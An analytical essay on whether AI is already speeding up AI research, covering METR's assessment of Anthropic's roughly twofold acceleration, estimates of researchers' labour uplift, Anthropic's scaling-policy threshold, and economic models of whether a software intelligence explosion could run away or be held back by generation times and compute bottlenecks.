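Shrinking doubling times, like those of METR's time horizon, show that growth is speeding up, though people sometimes take them as a sign of an approaching singularity. Under the theorem, only the generation time can show whether a singularity is possible. In the example with yearly rounds, the doubling time falls from a year to about a month by the fifth round, while the generation time stays at exactly one year and no singularity ever comes.

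### Solomonoff's doublings

The best-known illustration of a shrinking generation time is Solomonoff's, given here in Ord's simplified version. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI takes over their work. After the first doubling, the AI researchers also run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of year 4.

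Now suppose that no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Finished, no floor | Finished, six-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2 | 4 | year 3 | year 3 |
| 3 | 8 | year 3.5 | year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | year 3.75 | year 4 |
| 5 | 32 | year 3.875 | year 4.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | year 3.996 | year 7 |

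The two histories are identical for the first three and a half years. Without the floor, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, which is absurd if each doubling requires new chips. With the floor, there is no singularity, but most of the upheaval remains. Growth becomes exponential, with speed quadrupling every year, and by year 10 the computers are about 65,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times at the original pace.

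Solomonoff's own model in 1985 was more cautious because it included the money needed to buy hardware for AI researchers. He assumed that computing costs halved every four years and would fall faster as AI researchers joined the human ones. With spending of ten million dollars a year, the amount he had in mind, the model reached infinity about 11 years after the hardware for an AI community as large as the human one became affordable. With one million dollars a year, it took more than 21 years. He admitted that infinity was "a bit high", and expected the AI community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

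Ord thinks some kind of floor is very likely. The loops that improve AI differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their improvements would soon run out unless the slower loops kept up.

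If each round improves AI by a constant percentage, the explosion happens in phases. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over their work and the rounds get shorter, the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it flattens as AI approaches some limit. Growth is super-exponential only while the rounds are getting shorter. How long that phase lasts and how far it goes depend on how much of the work can be sped up, which we can't learn from the mathematics.

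### The end of the world on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the hyperbola for p = 2. On such a curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the singularity, as in Solomonoff's example. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that, under the formula, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

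The authors expected growth like this because people can communicate and cooperate. Animals in a crowded place compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly. A larger human population might be better at feeding and protecting its members, and would then grow faster. The argument for a software intelligence explosion is very close to this one, with AI researchers in place of people.

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect an infinite number of people. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that they chose 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Their paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years in either direction.

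The formula did very well for a generation.

| Middle of | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

For about thirty years, world population was slightly higher than the forecast. In 1987 *Science* published an item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to a list on Stuart Umpleby's website. Population fell behind the formula in about 1993, as the historian Alan MacEachern notes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

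But the feedback behind the curve, in which a larger population grows faster, had stopped working three decades earlier. Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) find that it broke down in the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate fell as the population rose. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, puts the peak in 1963, at just over 2% a year. By 1993 the formula implied growth of about 3% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Population stayed above the formula's predictions for so long because it had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s, and that lead took decades to disappear.

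The number of people still closely matched the formula in 1985. But the equation also requires the growth rate to rise with population, and checking that would have shown that the formula had failed about twenty years earlier.

Population growth slowed even though the world had not run out of room or food. Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for. Bradshaw and colleagues date the change to eight years before humanity began using more of the Earth's biological resources each year than the planet could renew. A self-reinforcing process can therefore end long before it reaches any physical limit, because of a factor the equation does not include.

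Even with hindsight, it is hard to say what the right curve was. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) refitted the hyperbola with modern data and found that it holds only from about 1700 to 2000, with the singularity moved to 2030. Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in that year. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) forecast a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's curve fits three centuries of data well, but its peak already looks too low, since the population is about 8.3 billion according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

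Ord's theorem would have ruled out von Foerster's singularity without any data on birth rates. The generation time of a human population is the average age of parents when their children are born, and it can't shrink towards zero because a pregnancy alone takes nine months. But nobody could have used the theorem to predict that growth would start to slow in the 1960s, at about three billion people, rather than at ten or a hundred billion. Likewise, a floor on AI's generation time would rule out a singularity, but we couldn't use it to predict how far AI will get before something else slows it down.

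## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The equations for an explosion assume that AI does the research, but a weaker feedback loop can start much earlier, when AI helps people do research faster. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can partly check the estimate of the speedup, but the 80% figure rests mostly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

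### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

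Anthropic decided what METR could see, although METR called its access unprecedented. METR had to request each item, and Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. The contract included a check of how Anthropic allocates its computing power, but Anthropic dropped it partway through, according to PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on 22 October. On 5 November, METR published a summary from which Anthropic had removed confidential information.

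### Twice as fast as what?

METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates. If a score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2. If a quantity grows exponentially, and used to triple every year but now grows ninefold a year, the acceleration is also 2, because it triples twice in the time it used to triple once.

The answer also depends on what the current rate is compared with. METR compares it with both the rate before the trend changed and the rate Anthropic would have today if it could not use AI. In an invented example from the report, a quantity that used to double every year now grows ninefold each year, but would only triple without AI. Measured in doublings per year, growth is about 3.2 times as fast as in the past, but only twice as fast as it would be without AI. Something else, such as more staff, accounts for the difference.

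METR could measure how much faster progress had become, but it had to use judgement to estimate how much of that was due to AI, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

### The evidence from benchmarks

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike the public index, it includes models that Anthropic never released, and METR dated these by the day most employees could first use them. Anthropic's best scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast.

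The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not, for example, the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

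When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. The first explanation fits the public scores, on which Anthropic appears to have spent part of this period catching up with OpenAI.

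Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's newer unreleased models rule out the view that the company made a single jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise continued at its old pace. He notes that one could argue for that view from the public models alone. The unreleased models also raised the estimate, which had been about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's recent Haiku models.

A jump and a steeper slope could both have happened. LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this fit the data quite well. Fitting one straight line to such data would overstate the slope, because it would count the jump as part of the trend. dprkay guessed that Anthropic had been moving about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace.

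Based on all the evidence, not just the AECI, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR was less sure about broader, vaguer work.

Even so, the finding surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR had also considered an acceleration this large unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and research needs computing power as well as people.

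### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI, did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Because the extra progress since October 2025 includes those early months, AI's share of the total should be below 80%.

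Anthropic's researchers disagree about the cause. METR's report quotes eleven of them, and by dprkay's count two ranked hiring first or second among the causes. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Progress may also have become easier for a while. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives reinforcement learning as an example of a method that yielded more progress for the same effort.

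The most specific challenge concerns experiment compute (or R&D compute), the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers much more experiment compute if AI lets them think up and program ten times as many experiments.

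Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes the researchers three times as productive and the company also triples their computing power, progress triples, and 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from labour. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to computing power. If Anthropic increased R&D compute by a factor of only about 1.7 (the square root of 3), AI's share would be about 57%.

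Tadepalli and METR may appear to disagree only because they are answering different questions. METR asks how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. If the company gave its researchers more computing power only because AI had made them so productive, the effect of that computing power counts as AI's under METR's definition. Tadepalli's split matters more for the future, because a feedback loop that needs ever more chips is slower than one that runs on software alone.

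Knowing how Anthropic divides its computing power between experiments and other uses would help settle how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR may have learned enough about that division to judge, but the public can't tell.

### What outsiders can conclude

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding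 up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

An outsider can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress on benchmark-like tasks has sped up. METR published the AECI scores on a graph, and other people have redrawn it in several ways. Anthropic also has little to gain from exaggerating the result while its chief executive is calling for a slower pace, though exaggeration could still help a company that is about to sell shares. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. The public evidence alone supports a factor of 1.5 about as well as a factor of 2.

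Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself wrote. METR has earned some trust here, since it took no money and reached a conclusion it had not expected. But much of the hidden evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

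Outsiders can conclude even less about other companies. METR has not done a similar assessment of OpenAI or Google, and a company that uses different methods or has less computing power could be getting more help from AI, or less.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they are working perhaps ten times as fast. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

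The first step separates growth in training compute from better methods that get more out of the same compute, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". Suppose progress used to be two units a year, one from better methods and one from growth in training compute. If progress rises to four units while training compute still provides one, better methods have to provide three, so Anthropic must be finding compute multipliers three times as fast as before. If training compute had provided a third of the earlier progress instead of half, the speed-up in finding them would be 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for a smaller speed-up or a smaller role for AI.

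Cotra's second step separates the contribution of researchers from that of experiments. Finding a better method takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and she assumes that the two matter about equally. In the standard formula, the pace of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

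The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a year of discoveries at the old pace made further discoveries twice as hard, and hiring and new chips just made up for it. At twice that pace, a year of discoveries makes the next ones four times as hard, but hiring and new chips still make up for only a factor of two. AI has to supply the other factor of two, which takes four times the labour because of the square root. The uplift must therefore keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks that after several months the figure of 4 to 9 rises to about 10, though she calls this very uncertain.

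She compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. This is better than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way and duplicate work. Anthropic probably could not have sped up this much no matter how many people it hired.

The arithmetic in all three steps is sound, but the steps magnify errors in the starting number. The first two steps give the following results for other overall speed-ups, assuming methods and training compute had contributed equally before.

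| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in finding methods | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of either 1.3 or 3. If AI caused all of it, the labour uplift could be from about 3 to 25, even before accounting for the third step. An uplift of 3 would make AI a very useful tool, while an uplift of 25 would let a researcher do a month's work in little more than a day.

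The result depends almost as much on the equal weights in the second step. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the 9 in the table falls to about 7. With a weight of 0.7 it falls to 5, and with 0.3 it rises to 39. The true weight at Anthropic is unknown, and it probably changes as one of the inputs becomes scarce.

The square-root formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. If every discovery required a fixed number of large experiments, no amount of labour would have doubled the pace. Davidson has seen economists endorse the strongest views of this kind. He thinks METR's result rules those views out, but doesn't rule out that computing power could become a bottleneck a bit later.

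But the assumption most likely to be wrong is that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased it in step with its researchers' productivity, then tripling the pace of discovery takes only three times the labour, along with three times the computing power. Cotra's 4 to 9 becomes 2 to 3, before the third step raises it again. This would be the largest downward correction to her estimate that leaves METR's headline figure unchanged.

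### Do researchers know how much faster they are?

Cotra found support for her estimate in reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Brinsa says the figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence.

METR had good reason to be careful, because its own research shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. In a trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

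The same trial would be much harder to run today. METR (2026) started a second one in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, which would have shown a tenfold speed-up.

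These trials don't refute the figure of 12, because they involved much weaker models, used by people outside the AI companies. The programmers' error in the first trial was also far too small to account for a figure that high. They thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when AI had raised it to 119%, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same proportion would reduce 12 to 8.

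A bigger problem is that people compare their speed with how long the same work would take without AI, even though they wouldn't have done all of that work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some ideas once went untested because programming them would have taken a day or two, and that people now try far more. Suppose a researcher used to run one experiment a week and now runs 12. The same work would take 12 weeks by hand, so the researcher would correctly answer "12 times" in the poll. But without AI, the researcher would have run only the most promising experiment. If that one is worth 10 units and each of the others is worth 1, a week's work is now worth 21 units instead of 10, so research has become about twice as productive.

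Cotra's calculation uses the second kind of number, the value of the extra work, but the polls may have measured something closer to the first. So the agreement between her 10 and the staff's 12 is less impressive than it looks.

Anthropic has cited a staff survey before, in its February 2026 risk report, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from such automation was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". An emoji poll is no better as evidence that AI's contribution is large.

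### Counting code and agents

Code output is easier to measure than research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the uplift from AI using Anthropic's published figures on its code output in the second quarter of 2026. He stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree.

The inference depends on how closely coding is tied to the rest of the job. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and each piece of code always needs the same amount of other work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could produce at most twice as much code, because the other work would then take all their time. So if output per person has risen well beyond that, either AI is also speeding up the other work, or people are doing less of it for each piece of code.

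Under the second possibility, more code may not bring proportionally more progress. One objection to Kwa's post is that when code is easier to produce, people may build and test more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before. A company could then write several times as much code and improve its products only slightly faster.

OpenAI has published similar numbers about itself. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving harder tasks to AI agents. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not increase as fast as these measures, because research has many potential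 bottlenecks.

Of these numbers, researchers' use of AI is growing fastest. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. dprkay notes that by mid-August, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth a day. Another year of monthly doubling would take that above $30 million a day, so the trend can't last long. These figures also measure the cost of the AI used rather than what it produced. A researcher who has ten agents try the same problem uses ten times as much AI as one who runs a single agent, and may get the same answer.

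In November, OpenAI published a second set of figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Alongside counts of code and experiments, it adds an "OpenAI ECI", the company's counterpart to Anthropic's AECI. Such an index is much more relevant than the counts because it measures how good the models are rather than how busy the researchers have been. But no outside group has checked OpenAI's figures, as METR did with Anthropic's.

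### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic promised to watch for this kind of speed-up in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of its models. The version in force since July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be progressing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research and development, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. A footnote explains that doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar than doubling the rate of progress.

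In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

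METR also assessed the report's conclusions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

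They are disagreeing about very small differences, and nobody can tell an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the answer therefore depends on how strictly one reads the policy. "Overall capabilities" could include the vaguer kinds of work for which METR was less sure of any speed-up, and a strict reader could say that Anthropic has not shown a doubling there. But the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, and it requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

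METR thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration, so in its view the second condition is probably met. Tadepalli's argument makes this less clear. The policy excludes speed-ups from faster growth in computing power, but doesn't specify whether that still applies when AI is the reason the company put more computing power into research. If that speed-up counts as AI's doing, Anthropic had probably reached its threshold by October 2026, or come too close to measure the difference.

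## Is the feedback strong enough to run away?

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and thought AI was the main reason. A speed-up like this can fade, persist or compound. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other inputs from outside the loop. They point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee this, although Good assumed it would.

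### Three rounds of research

The dividing line is r = 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. If each round of research doubles the total ever done, each round takes twice as much work as the one before. At the end of a round, the AI researchers switch to the improved software, so the same chips can run more of them.

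If the first round takes 12 months, r determines how long the next two take.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce after each round | 1.62 times larger | 2 times larger | 2.46 times larger |
| Round 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Round 2 | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Round 3 | 18.2 months | 12 months | 7.9 months |

When r is 1, the workforce doubles each time the work does, so every round takes a year and efficiency grows exponentially. When r is 0.7, the workforce falls further behind the work each round and progress slows. When r is 1.3, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the calculation stops it. The table leaves out the generation time, which would limit how short the rounds could get.

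A speed-up that fades can still be very large. Suppose r is 0.7, but automating research makes the workforce ten times as large overnight. The first round then takes 1.2 months. Each later round takes longer, but the pace takes almost four years to fall back to one round a year. By then the software is about 200 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about four times without the larger workforce.

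### What past research suggests about r

Nobody has observed AI doing all its own research, so researchers estimate r from fields of computing in which people did the work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential estimate in 2025. Their Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. For example, if software efficiency doubles every eight months while research effort doubles every 12, r is 1.5.

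Their estimates ranged from 1 to 4, and they concluded that the feedback loop was probably strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research could lead to far more advanced ones within months, on the same chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several other published estimates.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
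|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and the central estimate for chess implies that progress would fade. Comparisons with headcount can also make r look too high, because the number of chips researchers could use grew along with the number of researchers. Some of their discoveries depended on the extra chips, which would not be available in a software explosion.

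AI researchers may also waste more effort than people do. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expects more repetition and loss as companies put more agents and computing power into a problem. This is plausible because thousands of copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. Even good ideas must go through development before they improve a model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the potential gain in research productivity from the part that reaches a working successor after the whole development process.

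### More tasks, done more cheaply

Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, rejects the assumption in most estimates of r that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, the assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI model could replace a brilliant one.

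In Tadepalli's model, many tasks contribute to a research result. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the overall pace.

Suppose efficiency improves quickly, but people still have to do 10% of the tasks. If extra work on the other tasks cannot substitute for that work, research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, however many AI researchers there are. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. In both cases, the limit rises only if AI becomes more capable.

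Now suppose AI learns to do more and more tasks but doesn't get more efficient at any of them. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. The AI workforce stays the same size, so its progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

The two conditions for an explosion are

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort) > 1

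Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for that lack at all. As σ rises towards 1, the tasks that only people can do become less of a bottleneck, and the capability condition becomes easier to meet.

Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up with the next doubling.

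The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of this growth that came from software, because training compute would not grow in a software explosion. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed people on to estimate that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

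That conversion assumes the mix of short and long tasks in METR's test resembles the mix in AI research. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 task categories, but publishes only the totals.

Some important work may also be missing from any list of tasks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the hard-to-formalize work between tasks, and that work would remain a bottleneck. He cites programming, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster and it isn't clear that users are much better off. If AI never takes over some of this in-between work, the human-only share will stop shrinking and the capability condition will fail. METR's time horizon could keep doubling even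 then, because its test contains only specified tasks.

### What the 49% means

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing six inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing which input matters most. When they are ranked by the rate of efficiency progress, an explosion happened in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

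Efficiency progress is also the input on which estimates differ most. The falling price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test suggests that software makes AI about 3.2 times as efficient each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. But a study that retrained older model designs found that improvements that help models of every size equally raised efficiency by only about 9% a year.

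Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs the AI researchers, but not the chips that train new models or the chips that run experiments. A shortage of either could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. Other factors it omits could make an explosion more likely. If AI became far better than any person at choosing what to research, this would appear in the model only as doing one task more efficiently. The model also leaves some tasks to people at every stage, so it can't describe what would happen once AI did everything.

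### Are experiments the bottleneck?

AI systems that do research may come up with ideas very quickly, but they still need chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. In a software explosion, a vastly larger workforce of AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

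How much this would matter depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments more carefully, and complements if most of the extra researchers end up waiting for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

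The table shows how much research gets done if labour grows but computing power does not, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the pace. The middle column uses Cotra's square-root formula for estimating how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. The columns differ fairly little at ten times the labour but greatly at a thousand times, so a company may learn little from the first tenfold increase about the effect of the next hundredfold one.

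Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power were substitutes in their baseline model. The two were complements in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the best AI systems, since useful experiments may have to grow too.

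The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, a company with a fixed stock of chips can test many ideas, and more efficient software lets it test even more. If every serious test has to be nearly as large as the best existing model, the company can run only a few.

The retraining study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that small experiments would often miss the most valuable ideas. It accounts for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while other changes contributed only about 2.6. Much of the progress attributed to better software may therefore also have needed more chips.

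Experience at Anthropic, however, makes it unlikely that experiments are already a hard limit. Mowshowitz summarizes METR's assessment as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed, so it may have avoided a bottleneck by giving its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive.

Two of the paper's nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed the possible bottlenecks in a July 2026 note for METR. They did not consider the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

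Even if chips limit the software loop, AI could help produce more of them. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes loops in which AI improves chip technology and then chip production too. These would start more gradually than the software loop, but could also become very fast. A simpler loop already exists, in which a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. A shortage of chips might therefore delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

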